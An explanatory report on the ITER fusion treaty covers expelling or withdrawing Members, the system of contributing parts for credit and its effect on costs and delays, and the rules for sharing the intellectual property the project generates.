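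The law of state responsibility also allows an injured state to stop performing some obligations towards the wrongdoer until the wrong ends. But the injured state is Ukraine, which does not belong to ITER. The UN's International Law Commission left open in 2001 whether other states may take such measures on a victim's behalf. Even if they may, the measures have to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. The EU might justify withholding something it owes Russia on this basis, but it could not end Russia's membership.

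Ending the whole treaty would also require Russia's consent, because Article 24 allows termination at any time but only "by agreement of all Parties". The parties would also have to allow time for de-activation and provide the money for decommissioning. The ITER Organization is supposed to build up a fund for this while the reactor operates, so if the treaty ended before 2034 the parties would have to find the money elsewhere. The other six members could then sign a new treaty without Russia, but they would first have to transfer the site, the half-built machine and the nuclear licence to whatever body came next.

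Six Members could probably remove a seventh if it had committed a serious breach of the ITER Agreement itself and all six agreed to act. Neither condition holds for Russia. China and India would each have to vote for removal, and Science|Business noted that neither had condemned the invasion when Panek spoke. European Pravda argues that the main obstacle is political will rather than the law, and cites CERN's decision to end its cooperation with Russia. Political will matters for ITER too, but the EU's would not be enough without China's and India's, and even then the lack of a breach would be a real legal obstacle. Alice Teodorescu Måwe (2025), a Swedish member of the European Parliament, said in *Russia’s involvement in ITER*, a question to the Commission, that nobody can exclude one party without endangering the whole project.

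The other Members have more room for lesser steps. Panek thought some form of sanction was technically feasible and said that the EU could limit its own dealings with Russian companies. The Council could also reject Russian candidates for senior posts by weighted vote, including for the management positions that Mikhail Kovalchuk says Russians will get. It could do this only to a limited extent, because the staff must adequately reflect the Members' contributions.

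### What it costs to leave

Since October 2017, ten years after the Agreement came into force, any Member except Euratom, the Host Party, has been able to withdraw by notifying the depositary. Euratom cannot withdraw while the Agreement lasts. This protects the other six Members, since the reactor is in Europe, but it also means that the EU cannot threaten to withdraw over Russia.

Britain left without using the Article 26 procedure, which applies to the seven parties and not to the countries inside one of them. As ITER's *Brexit* (2020) explained, no EU country is a party to the Agreement. Euratom is, and the European Commission represents it on the Council. When Britain left Euratom, it also left ITER, and Euratom remained liable for the whole European share.

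A member's withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which its notice arrives. ITER's financial year is the calendar year, so if the United States gave notice at any time in 2027, it would leave on 31 December 2028. If it waited until 1 January 2028, it would have to stay until the end of 2029. It would keep its seat and its veto, including over the choice of a director-general, until it left.

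The United States would still owe its full 9.1 percent of the construction cost. Members pay nine tenths of their share in kind, so most of this debt would be hardware. American companies might have to go on making parts for years after their government had lost its vote. If construction became more expensive after 2028, the size of the debt would be unclear, because the Agreement does not specify whether a former Member owes a share of the cost at the time it left or of the final cost. The ITER Organization would have to document the details "in consultation with" Washington.

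The United States would save its 13 percent share of the operating costs. It would also avoid paying for decommissioning, because Article 26 charges a withdrawing party for this only if it leaves during operation. Research operation is due to start in 2034, so a Member that wanted to be sure of avoiding the cost would have to give notice by the end of 2032 and be out by the end of 2033. This gives a doubtful Member a peculiar incentive to leave before the reactor has produced any results.

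Under the annex on intellectual property, the licences that Members have granted each other survive a withdrawal, so American laboratories could go on using inventions from the construction years in publicly funded research. They could also read the scientific results, which the ITER Organization has to publish or otherwise make widely available after a reasonable time. But the United States would lose its right to new inventions, its place in planning the experiments and its claim to staff posts, even though it would have paid its full share of the reactor.

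These terms are much stricter than those of 1998, when the United States let an agreement expire and owed nothing more for construction. They probably deter withdrawal by a government that intends to keep its word. But Congress might pull the United States out and also refuse to pay, and the other Members would then have no easy way to collect.

### When a Member does not deliver

Article 25 contains the only procedure for settling disputes, and any settlement requires the parties' consent. The parties first consult each other. If that fails, either can ask the Council's chair to mediate. The chair must convene a meeting within 30 days of the request, conclude it within another 60, and then issue a report recommending a solution, which the parties do not have to accept. They "may agree" to go on to arbitration or another procedure, but no court has automatic jurisdiction, so a Member that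 expects to lose can decline.

The Agreement contains no fines, interest on arrears or loss of votes for a Member that stays in the project but delivers late. It does provide for schedules, annual plans, audits and a director-general who monitors progress. A Member can also have a lawful reason not to deliver, because Article 20 does not oblige any Member to transfer equipment or technology in breach of its own export-control laws. The other Members could respond by holding back their own contributions, but this would delay a reactor that they need as much as the late Member does.

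In its annual review of Fusion for Energy's spending for 2021, the European Parliament noted with concern that Russia, as a Member, had obligations to deliver to the site in France. It saw a high risk of delays and higher costs for the project and called for ways to reduce that risk, according to its summary.

In practice, ITER relies on each Member's interest in seeing the machine finished, and on the contracts its companies would lose if it stopped delivering. This works reasonably well for a government that wants the results and has only fallen behind, but much less well for one that finds delay useful, because a Member that stopped delivering would keep its vote on the director-general and the budget, and in 2036 on whether the treaty continues.

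## How do members pay in parts instead of money, and what has that cost?

ITER's Members pay for much of the reactor by building it. Each Member's industry makes a set of parts, and the Member gets credit for them at a value that all seven agreed in advance. Governments like this because the money goes to their own companies. This arrangement also makes the project hard to manage, and ITER is now due to start its main experiments about twelve years later than its Council planned in 2010.

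### How a part becomes a payment

Article 8 of the treaty, in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets Members contribute in cash or in kind. Contributions in kind are parts, materials and services, as well as staff whom a Member lends to the ITER Organization. Separate documents give the amounts. A part turns into a payment in five steps:

1. The negotiators divided the reactor into packages, such as a set of coils or the cooling system, and gave each one a value in the ITER Unit of Account. One unit was worth 1,000 US dollars in January 1989.
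2. They allotted the packages to the Members, who make up the rest of their shares in cash.
3. For each package, the ITER Organization and a Member's Domestic Agency sign a procurement arrangement with technical specifications and a list of milestones.
4. The Domestic Agency places contracts with companies and pays them.
5. The companies usually ship the parts straight to the site in France, where the ITER Organization inspects them. Whenever the Member reaches a milestone and the ITER Organization has checked the paperwork, it releases part of the package's value as credit.

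The unit of account keeps the shares stable through decades of inflation and across seven economies. Each year the director-general updates its value in euros in line with European consumer prices. ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) puts it at 1,975.41 euros for 2023 and 2,082.08 euros for 2024. A package's value in units does not depend on what it costs to make. According to Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), an agency has met its obligation when it has earned the full value of the arrangement, "independently of the actual cost incurred".

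Russia, for example, is responsible for all of poloidal field coil number 1, one of six ring-shaped magnets that go around the vacuum vessel. At the end of 2024 the coil was in France being prepared for a low-temperature test, and Russia had received 60 percent of the credit for it, according to ITER Organization's *Staffing and Financial Data*. Suppose, for round numbers, that the coil is worth 10,000 units. Russia would then have earned 6,000 units, or 12.5 million euros at the 2024 rate, and could expect another 4,000 after the remaining milestones. If the factory's bill had doubled from 20 to 40 million euros, Russia would still get 10,000 units in total and would have to cover the extra 20 million itself.

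Europe's parts have cost far more than the credit it has earned for them. Fusion for Energy has spent more than 7 billion euros on ITER and related projects. Even if this includes all of the 2.4 billion euros that Europe had paid to the ITER Organization in cash by the end of 2024, about 4.6 billion remains. By then Europe had earned about 846,000 units for parts, including those that Japan makes on its behalf, worth 1.8 billion euros at the 2024 rate. Some of the 2.8 billion euro difference arises because an agency pays for work before it earns the credit, and some because money went to other fusion projects, but these are unlikely to explain all of it.

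Under ITER's rules, a Member that hands a package over to the ITER Organization must pay cash for the difference between the package's estimated cost and its credit. These payments came to 9 million euros in 2024.

The fixed value suits governments that do not trust each other's bookkeeping. They do not have to audit Chinese wages or American overheads, and a Member with inefficient factories cannot pass its extra costs on to the other six. But Members also do not have to report what a part really cost, so the project has never had a reliable figure for its total cost. The system also made design changes contentious, because an agency that had to alter a part at the ITER Organization's request got no credit for the added expense.

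### What each Member has paid

Members supply most of the ITER machine as parts, but they also contribute billions of euros in cash. *Status of ITER* (Abreu and Pitts, 2026), slides by two of the project's scientists, puts the share of the machine that comes from the Members' own procurement at about 90 percent. That figure covers only the hardware, though people often apply it to the Members' whole contribution. The accounts show that by the end of 2024 the ITER Organization had received 5.35 billion euros in cash and had booked the parts at about 3.1 billion. These figures do not support Nuclear Engineering International's claim that Members contribute little money in practice.

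| Member | Cash paid by end of 2024 (million euros) | Credit for parts (thousand units) | Share of all credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union (Euratom) | 2,361 | 657 | 36.4% |
| China | 505 | 190 | 10.5% |
| India | 496 | 185 | 10.2% |
| Japan | 441 | 358 | 19.8% |
| South Korea | 493 | 174 | 9.6% |
| Russia | 475 | 133 | 7.4% |
| United States | 581 | 110 | 6.1% |
| Total | 5,351 | 1,807 | 100% |

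Cash pays for the ITER Organization's staff, for assembly and for the equipment it buys directly. The parts also look cheap compared with the cash because the accounts record them at their agreed values and because the Members have not yet finished many of them.

Japan's credit is about twice what its 9.1 percent share would suggest, because in the 2005 bargain over the site Euratom agreed that Japanese suppliers would make part of what Europe owed. By the end of 2024, this work accounted for 189,000 of Japan's 358,000 units of credit. If Europe gets the credit instead, its share of the total rises to 46.8 percent and Japan's falls to 9.3 percent, close to what each owes.

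The United States has earned the least credit for parts and has paid more cash than any other Member except Europe. Each Member's cash bill is adjusted for the difference between the value of its packages and its agreed share, so a Member with fewer packages pays more. In 2024 the ITER Organization asked the United States for 62 million euros and China for 31 million. Low credit can also mean that parts are late, because the table counts only the milestones a Member has reached. The United States and India have also paid their cash late at times.

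France is not a Member, but it pays a fifth of the European contribution to construction. That is 9.09 percent of the total, the same share as China or the United States.

### Who makes what

Each Member wanted its own industry to learn, so they split up several of the most instructive packages instead of giving each one to the cheapest competent supplier. The Members' shares below come from the ITER Organization, though some of Europe's are calculated as the remainder.

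| Package | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Superconducting cable for the toroidal field coils, the large D-shaped magnets around the plasma | Japan 25%, South Korea 20.2%, EU 20.2%, Russia 19.3%, United States 7.8%, China 7.5% |
| Winding of the toroidal field coils | EU 10 coils, Japan 9, including a spare |
| Vacuum vessel sectors | EU 5, South Korea 4 |
| Gyrotrons, the microwave sources that heat the plasma | Japan 8, Russia 8, EU 6, India 2 |
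| First wall, the panels that face the plasma | EU 47.6%, Russia 39.7%, China 12.7% |
| Shield blocks behind the first wall | China 50.2%, South Korea 49.8% |

Six of the seven Members, all but India, therefore learned to make the most demanding cable in the machine. Only Europe and South Korea learned to make the vacuum vessel. Gyrotron production is also uneven, with India due to supply 2 of the 24 and the United States none. Members that did not make a part depend on the treaty's intellectual property rules to learn how the others made it.

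Parts often pass through several countries before they reach France. Japan made the cable for the central solenoid, the magnet in the middle of the machine, and the United States winds it into modules. Europe and Japan wound the toroidal field coils, and Japan made all their steel cases. The divertor, which removes heat and waste gas at the bottom of the chamber, has targets from Europe and Japan and a central dome from Russia. Russia also tests samples of the European and Japanese targets, and a group led by a Chinese institute in Chengdu has the contract to assemble the finished units.

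Dividing the work among six countries, two of them rivals of the United States, worked well for the toroidal field coils, which are large and precise magnets. The Members delivered all of the cable, and all 19 coils were in France by December 2023, years behind the original schedule. According to Abreu and Pitts, the supply chain for such coils is now well established.

### Why parts hold Members together

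If each Member owed only money, losing one small contributor would leave a gap of 9.1 percent, which the other six could cover by each paying about a tenth more. Covering for a Member that owes parts is much harder, unless the package is split and a second Member already has the factories and trained welders. South Korea, for example, took over two of Europe's vessel sectors.

Every Member is also the sole supplier of something the reactor needs:

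- China makes the feeders, which bring power and coolant to the magnets.
- India makes the cryostat, the steel container around the whole machine.
- Japan makes the cases for the toroidal field coils.
- South Korea makes the thermal shield, which protects the cold magnets from heat.
- Russia makes the switching equipment that drains the magnets' energy in an emergency.
- The United States makes the central solenoid and the main cooling system.

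Europe, which also puts up most of the buildings, could not easily be replaced by anyone.

Each Member is valuable to the others because its parts would be slow to replace. If the United States stopped making its solenoid, for example, another supplier would have to build or convert a factory, qualify its methods and then spend years on production.

The project depends less on a Member as its parts arrive. Russia has delivered all of its cable, and at the end of 2024 it had earned 81 percent of the credit for the upper ports of the vessel, so the other Members would lose less if it left now than they would have in 2015. But it had earned only 64 percent for the switching equipment, 15 percent for the dome and less than 1 percent for its first-wall panels. Sanctions have since held up some of its parts, so payment in parts can also leave the project waiting for equipment that a Member is willing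 to supply.

The other tie is political, because the companies and laboratories that get the contracts have a reason to lobby for the project. The United States has awarded more than 1,000 design or manufacturing contracts for ITER since 2007, in 46 states and the District of Columbia. Japan reports more than 1,000 contracts and Russia 800, although the agencies may count them differently. A US withdrawal today would cancel work in most states, an argument that ITER's American supporters did not have in 1998.

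Contracts alone can't explain why the Members have stayed. Britain had valuable ITER contracts and still chose to stay out, and the US Congress could spend its ITER money on other fusion projects at home. Contracts give a government more to lose by leaving, but one that doubts the project's value can still leave.

### What shared manufacture costs

When Members split a package, they pay to set up several production lines for one product. Europe and South Korea each had to learn to form and weld the same 440-tonne sectors to millimetre tolerances. Four Members developed gyrotrons for an order of 24. Each line has its own prototypes, tests and inspectors, and none makes enough units to become very efficient. The fixed credits don't show this expense, because each Member pays for its own line.

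The duplicate production lines have some value as insurance. In 2016, when Europe's sectors fell behind, the ITER Organization itself ordered two extra sectors from South Korea, which was already making sectors of its own. Without a second line, it would have had to wait for Europe.

Each split also adds a place where parts from different countries have to fit together. If the designers change one component, agencies in several countries may have to change theirs, reopen contracts with their suppliers and argue over who pays. For example, Europe, Russia and China now each have to adapt their production because Baseline 2024 replaced beryllium with tungsten as the first-wall material. There are good technical reasons for the change, including tungsten's much higher melting point, but a single manufacturer could have made it with one set of tests.

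Article 7 makes the director-general responsible for the quality of the parts and for accepting finished work, but he has little power over the companies and agencies that supply them. The companies have contracts with the Domestic Agencies, which answer to their own governments. He can refuse a part and withhold the credit for it, but he cannot fine the company, replace it or order the agency to spend more money. If the part is already in France and the assembly crews are waiting for it, refusing it may hurt his own schedule more than it hurts the Member.

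Pietro Barabaschi, the current director-general, is critical of the arrangement. In *ITER*, slides for a symposium in Tokyo, Barabaschi (2026) listed organisational complexity and political compromises as the top causes of increased cost, ahead of technical complexity, growing requirements and the problems of building things for the first time. He thinks ITER could have been faster and cheaper, and his first piece of advice is to "avoid problematic sharing of deliveries". He has an interest in blaming a structure he inherited, but he also has more experience of it than almost anyone else.

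### From 5 billion euros to more than 20 billion

When the parties signed the treaty in 2006, the usual estimate for construction was about 5 billion euros. The first full baseline, which the Council approved in July 2010, moved the first plasma from 2018 to late 2019.

| Plan | First plasma or start of research | Operation with deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 baseline | 2019 | 2027 |
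| 2016 baseline | 2025 | 2035 |
| Baseline 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The dates for tritium operation measure the delay better than the dates for first plasma. The 2016 plan called for a brief, weak first plasma in 2025, followed by years of further assembly. Baseline 2024 drops this step and starts in 2034 with a more complete machine, so comparing 2025 with 2034 overstates the delay. Tritium operation slipped by about eight years between the first two plans and by about four in the latest one. Abreu and Pitts give 2044 as the target for the tenfold gain.

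Costs rose as well. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that Europe's contribution would be 7.2 billion euros in 2008 prices, up from an earlier figure of 2.7 billion, and EU governments capped it at 6.6 billion for the years to 2020. For 2021 to 2027 the EU set aside another 5.6 billion. The ITER Organization had estimated that the whole project would cost about 20 billion euros, and in July 2024 Barabaschi said the new plan would add roughly 5 billion.

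Other estimates of the total cost are much larger. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, reported that the estimate for the American share had grown from 1.1 billion dollars to about 4 billion. The United States has one of eleven shares, so this would imply about 44 billion dollars for the whole project. In 2018 Paul Dabbar, an under secretary at the Energy Department, told a Senate committee that ITER would cost 65 billion dollars, when the ITER Organization's own figure was about 22 billion.

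Much of the difference comes from the way the Members pay. The ITER Organization counts parts at their agreed values, while a national agency counts what it spends, including staff, development work and overruns. American estimates also allow for future inflation and unforeseen problems, which the agreed values do not. Scaling up from one country assumes that all seven Members have the same costs, but a Chinese or Indian factory probably does not charge what an American one does. So 65 billion dollars is probably too high, and a total based on agreed values is certainly too low.

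ITER's accounts leave out much of the project's cost. They value the unfinished machine at 8.5 billion euros at the end of 2024. About 5.4 billion of this is the ITER Organization's own spending, and the other 3.1 billion is the agreed value of the parts from all seven Members. Fusion for Energy alone has spent more than twice that 3.1 billion.

Part of the rise is unrelated to the Members' accounting. Fusion for Energy estimates that supply problems during the pandemic and inflation after the invasion of Ukraine added 224 million euros, in 2008 prices, to its final cost. The increases before 2020 were much larger.

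### The 2013 assessment and what changed

Much of the early delay came from starting before the project was ready. The ITER Organization had to hire its staff and begin signing procurement arrangements at the same time. According to CERN Courier's *CERN and ITER cooperate* (2014), it had too few people, and the magnets needed many more detailed studies before the agencies could start to build them. CERN, which had just finished the magnets for its own large collider, helped ITER from 2008 through contracts worth more than 14 million Swiss francs, including work on superconductors, welding and materials.

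The treaty requires an outside review of ITER's management every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, led the 2013 review. He criticised the ITER Organization for slow decisions, too many senior managers and a schedule that nobody could believe. He also found that the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies were working towards different goals. His eleven recommendations included replacing the director-general sooner than planned. The Council kept the report confidential, but its summary leaked early in 2014.

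The criticism of the agencies follows from the way they earn credit. An agency did well if it delivered its own packages at the lowest cost to its government, so it had no reason to spend extra on a change that would make another Member's part easier to install.

On 5 March 2015 the Council appointed Bernard Bigot, a former head of France's atomic energy commission, as director-general. He asked for and got more authority over technical decisions. He also set up joint teams for some of the most difficult work and a board where the heads of the Domestic Agencies sat with the ITER Organization's managers. The Members created a Reserve Fund, managed by the ITER Organization, to pay the agencies for changes the organization has requested since Bigot's appointment. In 2024 the organization paid almost 40 million euros out of the fund.

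The Reserve Fund was probably the most useful of these reforms. The disputes had arisen because the agencies had to choose between their own budgets and the good of the machine, and the fund removed that choice. But the reforms did not give the director-general control over the companies, and the project also missed the new schedule the Council adopted in 2016.

### Parts that did not fit

The first vessel sectors to arrive in France had misshapen joints. Abreu and Pitts explain that engineers had already identified these faults when crews lowered a module into the pit in May 2022. The French nuclear regulator had also withheld approval for welding the first sectors at the beginning of that year. After the module was lowered, the ITER Organization concluded that welding it to its neighbours in the pit would be too difficult.

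Engineers also found leaks in the thermal shield's cooling pipes, which chloride had corroded until they cracked. Abreu and Pitts say the reactor could not have run if crews had finished it without noticing the leaks. Repair teams machined 2 millimetres off the panels, replaced the pipes and polished the surfaces instead of coating them with silver. The shields inside the cryostat had the same fault, but some were already out of reach, so crews are adding new pipes and leaving the old ones unused.

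The repairs halted module assembly for nearly two years. Crews had to take finished modules apart, starting with the coils they had attached.

Shared manufacture may not have caused these defects, even though parts from different countries did not fit. The sectors that crews repaired first, numbers 6 and 7, both came from South Korea, as did the thermal shield. A single supplier might have made the same mistakes on its first attempt. The ITER Organization itself also decided to go ahead with a module it knew was faulty.

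The way the Members pay may have contributed less directly. The ITER Organization did not choose the manufacturers and could not easily send 440 tonnes of steel back to South Korea. By the end of 2024 it had released all the credit for the Korean sectors, including those it had needed to repair. An ordinary customer would have had a contract with the manufacturer and could have withheld payment.

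### How much of the delay is due to sharing?

About eight of the twelve years of delay were already in the 2016 schedule, so the pandemic, the corroded pipes and the war in Ukraine, which all came later, cannot explain them. Those eight years came from the unfinished design, the shortage of staff, the difficulty of making new kinds of components and the conflicts that Madia described. Shared manufacture directly caused the conflicts. It also made the unfinished design more damaging, because seven agencies needed complete specifications before they could place their contracts.

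The other four years have more mixed causes. The ITER Organization attributes the delays before Baseline 2024 to the pandemic and to the difficulty of making components such as the vessel sectors for the first time. Abreu and Pitts add nuclear licensing. None of these results from contributing parts instead of money, although having many suppliers in many countries makes the project more exposed to a pandemic.

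ITER would probably have missed its first dates by years even if one government had had full control of it. Germany built Wendelstein 7-X, a smaller fusion experiment of a different type, largely as a national project, and it started in 2015, about nine years late and at roughly twice the planned cost. ITER is far larger and must obtain a nuclear licence.

Faster module assembly is further evidence that inexperience was a major factor. Assembling a module took 18 months in 2021, then 7.5 months for module 7 and 6.5 months for module 6, although the Members and the way they contribute did not change. New managers and new assembly contracts also helped, so experience doesn't explain all of the improvement.

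Shared manufacture seems to have caused some of the first eight years of delay and a smaller part of the last four, and to have made most other problems slower and more expensive to fix. Nobody can say how much sooner ITER would have been ready with a single builder, but the seven governments probably would not have agreed to pay for the reactor without shared manufacture.

### The record since 2024

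The project answers its critics by saying it has kept to the new plan. According to Barabaschi, by the end of 2025 its cost index was 1.15 and its schedule index 1.03, meaning it was under budget and slightly early. ITER reported that in November 2025 the Council also noted that Members were delivering key parts on time. This suggests that payment in parts can work reasonably well when the design is stable and the schedule is realistic.

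The largest contributor has a weaker record. Fusion for Energy completed 91 percent of the milestones due in 2025, its best result ever. The hardest assembly work, welding all nine sectors into a ring, is still to come.

The Members have not fully paid for the plan either. The Council endorsed Baseline 2024 "without prejudice to the domestic process of approval by the Members". In 2024 the ITER Organization paid out 711 million euros, took in 442 million, and covered the difference from its cash reserves. The EU has cut its budget for Fusion for Energy by 1.05 billion euros for 2023 to 2025, or 18.9 percent of the total for 2021 to 2027. It is now negotiating the budget for 2028 to 2034, and Renouveau & Démocratie (2026), a union of EU staff, says the Commission wants a substantial additional contribution to ITER. The union, which is defending its members' jobs, also says the ITER Council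 has approved compulsory staff cuts.

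## Who owns the knowledge that ITER produces?

A Member that contributes parts to ITER learns mainly how to make those parts. But Computer Weekly's *ITER workshop highlights the role of computing technology in nuclear fusion* says that one of the project's secondary goals is a worldwide fusion industry, so that many regions know enough to run their own power plants. The ITER Agreement therefore has an Annex on Information and Intellectual Property, which gives each Member rights to what the others invent.

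The inventor keeps ownership of intellectual property from ITER, and the other Members get a licence. They pay nothing to use it for public research and commercial rates to use it for power plants. The owner can usually refuse any other use. Trade secrets have more protection. The project's staff sometimes overstate the Members' rights. An ITER presentation at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026) in Trieste included the line "All intellectual property is shared by the seven members".

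### Free, paid and voluntary licences

Article 10 of the treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, commits the Members to the "widest appropriate dissemination" of the information and intellectual property they generate. They must also treat each other equally, so the United States could not license an ITER invention to Japan for free and charge China for the same use. The ITER Organization can delay publishing its scientific results until inventors have applied for patents, because an invention generally can't be patented once it is public.

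The Annex treats inventions and know-how differently depending on where they came from. Generated Intellectual Property is what the Members, their contractors or the ITER Organization produce while carrying out the treaty. Background Intellectual Property is what a party held before the treaty came into force or developed outside it.

| What another Member wants to use | Public fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other fields |
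|---|---|---|---|
| Generated Intellectual Property of a Member or its contractors | Free and irrevocable | Owner must offer a licence on commercial terms | Encouraged only |
| Background Intellectual Property that is not secret | Free and irrevocable | Owner must try to sell the part or a licence on commercial terms | Encouraged only |
| Background trade secrets | Owner must try to sell the part or a licence on commercial terms | Owner must try to sell the part or a licence on commercial terms | Encouraged only |
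| Inventions of the ITER Organization | Free and irrevocable, for private research too | ITER Organization must offer a licence on commercial terms | ITER Organization must offer a licence on commercial terms |

The free licence to Background Intellectual Property covers only inventions that a supplier has built into a part for ITER. The project must also need the invention to build, run or repair the machine, or the Council must decide before a purchase that it is necessary. The Annex does not cover a company's other patents. Members can pass this licence on only to their research institutes and universities, but they can pass on a free licence to Generated Intellectual Property to anyone on their territory who works in a publicly sponsored fusion programme, including companies.

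For commercial fusion, the owner of an ITER invention must offer the other Members a licence on terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else, and they can sublicense the invention to their own companies. Once the owner has offered such terms, it can't refuse the licence, and it can revoke the licence only if the licensee breaks the contract. This protects latecomers well when the owner already has other licensees. If it has none, there is no price to compare with, and the owner could ask for a very high one. The other Member could then complain only through the treaty's ordinary dispute procedure, which produces a binding ruling only if both sides agree to one.

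### Trade secrets

A patent gives its owner a temporary monopoly in exchange for publishing the invention, so licensing it to six other governments reveals nothing new. But a trade secret loses its value once competitors know it, so companies would have been unlikely to bid for ITER contracts if that meant giving their manufacturing methods to every other Member.

Under the Annex, the ITER Organization gets a free, irrevocable licence to use a supplier's confidential information, but only to build, operate, maintain and repair the machine. The supplier has to mark the information as confidential, and the ITER Organization has to protect it and pay for any damage its misuse causes. The other Members get no free access, even for public research. The supplier only has to use its "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the finished part, on terms no worse than other customers get.

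The Annex covers know-how only "in written or otherwise documented form", so it doesn't cover a technician's undocumented sense of when a weld is about to crack. The supplier doesn't have to license that knowledge, and the Annex doesn't stop the technician from teaching it to somebody else.

### Peaceful use and export controls

Article 20 requires Members to use ITER technology only for peaceful purposes and bars them from passing it to third parties for nuclear weapons or any other non-peaceful purpose. Members may still use technology they developed or acquired independently of ITER for their own purposes, including military ones.

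The treaty provides no inspectors to check this. The Members agree to take "appropriate measures" and to consult each other about problems. The Council can propose ITER equipment or technology for international export-control lists, but only unanimously. A Member that wanted to keep buying or selling an item could therefore block the proposal.

The same article makes an exception for national export controls and related laws. This exception takes priority over equal treatment because Article 10 applies only "subject to this Agreement". A government can also change its laws after signing. If the United States tightened its controls on China but not on Japan, it could lawfully send Japan drawings that it withheld from China. The treaty has no test of whether the controls are reasonable. The United States had insisted on Western export controls when it first discussed a joint reactor in 1985,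 and it would probably not have signed in 2006 without a similar safeguard.

Export controls therefore weaken the free licences without cancelling them. A Chinese laboratory can read an American patent and has the right to use it in public research, but it might not get the drawings, software or materials needed to make the invention work.

### After a Member leaves

Licences survive both a Member's withdrawal and the end of the treaty, and the remaining Members keep their rights to the departing country's inventions. The commercial rules should survive too, because the Annex preserves obligations as well as rights. Article 26 also preserves continuing obligations that arose before the withdrawal, probably including the duty to make only peaceful use of technology the country had already received.

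Even if the other six Members found a legal way to expel Russia, it would probably keep its free research licences to everything the project had generated up to then, which limits what the Members could achieve by expelling anyone.

### One gyrotron, three users

Russia is due to supply 8 of the 24 gyrotrons that will heat ITER's plasma. Suppose that a Russian institute builds one with three ingredients, invented here for illustration:

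- an old patent on the cavity, where a beam of electrons gives up its energy as microwaves
- a secret recipe for the cathode, the part that emits the electrons
- a new cooling system, which the institute developed and patented under its ITER contract

A US laboratory working on publicly funded fusion could use the cooling system without paying, because it is Generated Intellectual Property. It could also use the cavity patent, provided ITER needs it. In both cases the licence goes to the United States, which sublicenses it to the laboratory. The cathode recipe is a trade secret, so the laboratory would have to buy a licence or buy gyrotrons from the institute. The institute would meet its obligation by making a reasonable offer, even if the laboratory couldn't afford it.

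A Chinese company that wanted to build a commercial fusion plant would have to pay for everything. It would have the strongest claim to the cooling system, because Russia must offer China a licence that China can pass on. For the cavity and the cathode, the institute only has to try to sell the parts on reasonable terms or license the technology. If the company worked for China's public fusion programme, it could get the cooling system for free but not the cavity patent, which China can sublicense only to institutes and universities. If the company wanted to make industrial furnaces, the institute could refuse its request.

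The ITER Organization could use all three ingredients, including the recipe, to run and repair the gyrotron, but it couldn't give the recipe to the American laboratory. It is less clear whether it could show the recipe to a Japanese company hired to make a replacement. The Annex's provisions on secrets let the ITER Organization use them for construction and repair but, unlike the clauses on patents, don't mention sublicensing. The answer would probably depend on the confidentiality arrangement with the institute.

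Export controls could still block any of these transfers. Russian law might stop the institute from sending the drawings abroad, and the United States or China could restrict what their own companies and laboratories send back.

### Putting the rules into contracts

The treaty binds seven governments, but companies and laboratories make most of the inventions. Each Member therefore has to write the Annex's terms into its contracts, and its contractors have to do the same with their suppliers.

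In April 2008, the US Department of Energy attached the Annex to its contract for running Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which manages the American contribution. The laboratory must include the ITER terms in all subcontracts for research or technical data, at every level. Under Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Patent Rights* (2025), a company can keep ownership of an invention but automatically grants the other Members a free licence for public research. If the company doesn't report the invention to the department within two months of the inventor reporting it internally, the department can take ownership.

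Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Technical Data* (2025) sets out the American rules on trade secrets. A company can generally keep its secrets and deliver only "form, fit, and function" data, which cover a part's size, connections and performance but not how to make it. It must still license secrets to the ITER Organization where the machine needs them. For other Members' public research, the company "shall grant" a commercial licence or supply the part, a firmer duty than the treaty's, which requires only best efforts. But the department can waive this duty for good cause, even before the company signs the contract.

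Suppliers also have to declare the intellectual property they already own. They list patents, copyright, software and databases, trademarks, and trade secrets on ITER's *Declaration of Background Intellectual Property* (2024), the form for the ITER Organization's own contracts. For each trade secret, they give a title and a description, name any outsiders who know it, and state whether those people have signed a confidentiality agreement. A company with nothing to declare still has to return the form.

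Fusion for Energy, the European agency, has stricter terms to stop contractors from passing off new work as old. Under the model clauses in its *Intellectual Property Provisions*, a contractor can't claim ownership of background intellectual property that it failed to declare, though the agency may agree to a late addition. If the contractor applies for a related patent within 24 months of finishing, the invention counts as a product of the contract unless the contractor proves otherwise.

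The Members upload their declarations to a database that the ITER Organization runs. In an undated article on how Members share inventions, ITER counted 33 records, which is very few for a project with thousands of contracts. In one of them, Hyun-Kook Shin of the Korean agency declared a clamping tool that lets one person assemble a stack of electrical components, a job that previously needed three. Specialists from the agencies have met every year since 2009 to discuss the database and related problems. Takano (2016), in *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*, expected the number of records to grow. These accounts give no figure for licences, so it is hard to know how often one Member has used another's invention.

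### Private fusion companies

The treaty was written with governments and their suppliers in mind. When it was signed, almost no private fusion industry existed. Dozens of companies now have billions of dollars in investment, and many want ITER's data. In late 2023 the Council asked the ITER Organization and the Domestic Agencies to work with these companies.

More than thirty companies came to a workshop at the ITER site in May 2024. David Kingham of Tokamak Energy, a British company, complained that information was hard to get except through personal contacts with ITER's scientists. ITER said the project had more than a million documents and no adequate central catalogue. Many also contained Background Intellectual Property owned by others, so staff had to check them before release. The companies wanted to know what had failed as well as what had worked, so that they would not pay to repeat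 the same tests.

The ITER Organization opened a help desk that November. Staff screen each document for export controls and intellectual property, and the company signs a user agreement (Coblentz, *Launch of the Private Sector Fusion Engagement project*, 2024). In April 2025, 14 companies and 600 documents were in the process (ITER Business Forum, *IBF 25 Private Sector Perspectives*, 2025). A year later the ITER Organization had shared more than 10,000 documents (ITER, *Private Sector Fusion Engagement Project*), which is still only about one percent of the archive.

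To get access to ITER's knowledge, a company must be based in a Member country, and Alain Bécoulet of the ITER Organization said that a Member should nominate it, according to Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights*. Science|Business reported at the time of the 2024 workshop that companies based wholly in Britain do not get all of this knowledge. So British companies, including pioneers like Tokamak Energy, have worse access than companies from China or, in principle, Russia. Some companies also doubted they had much to learn from ITER.

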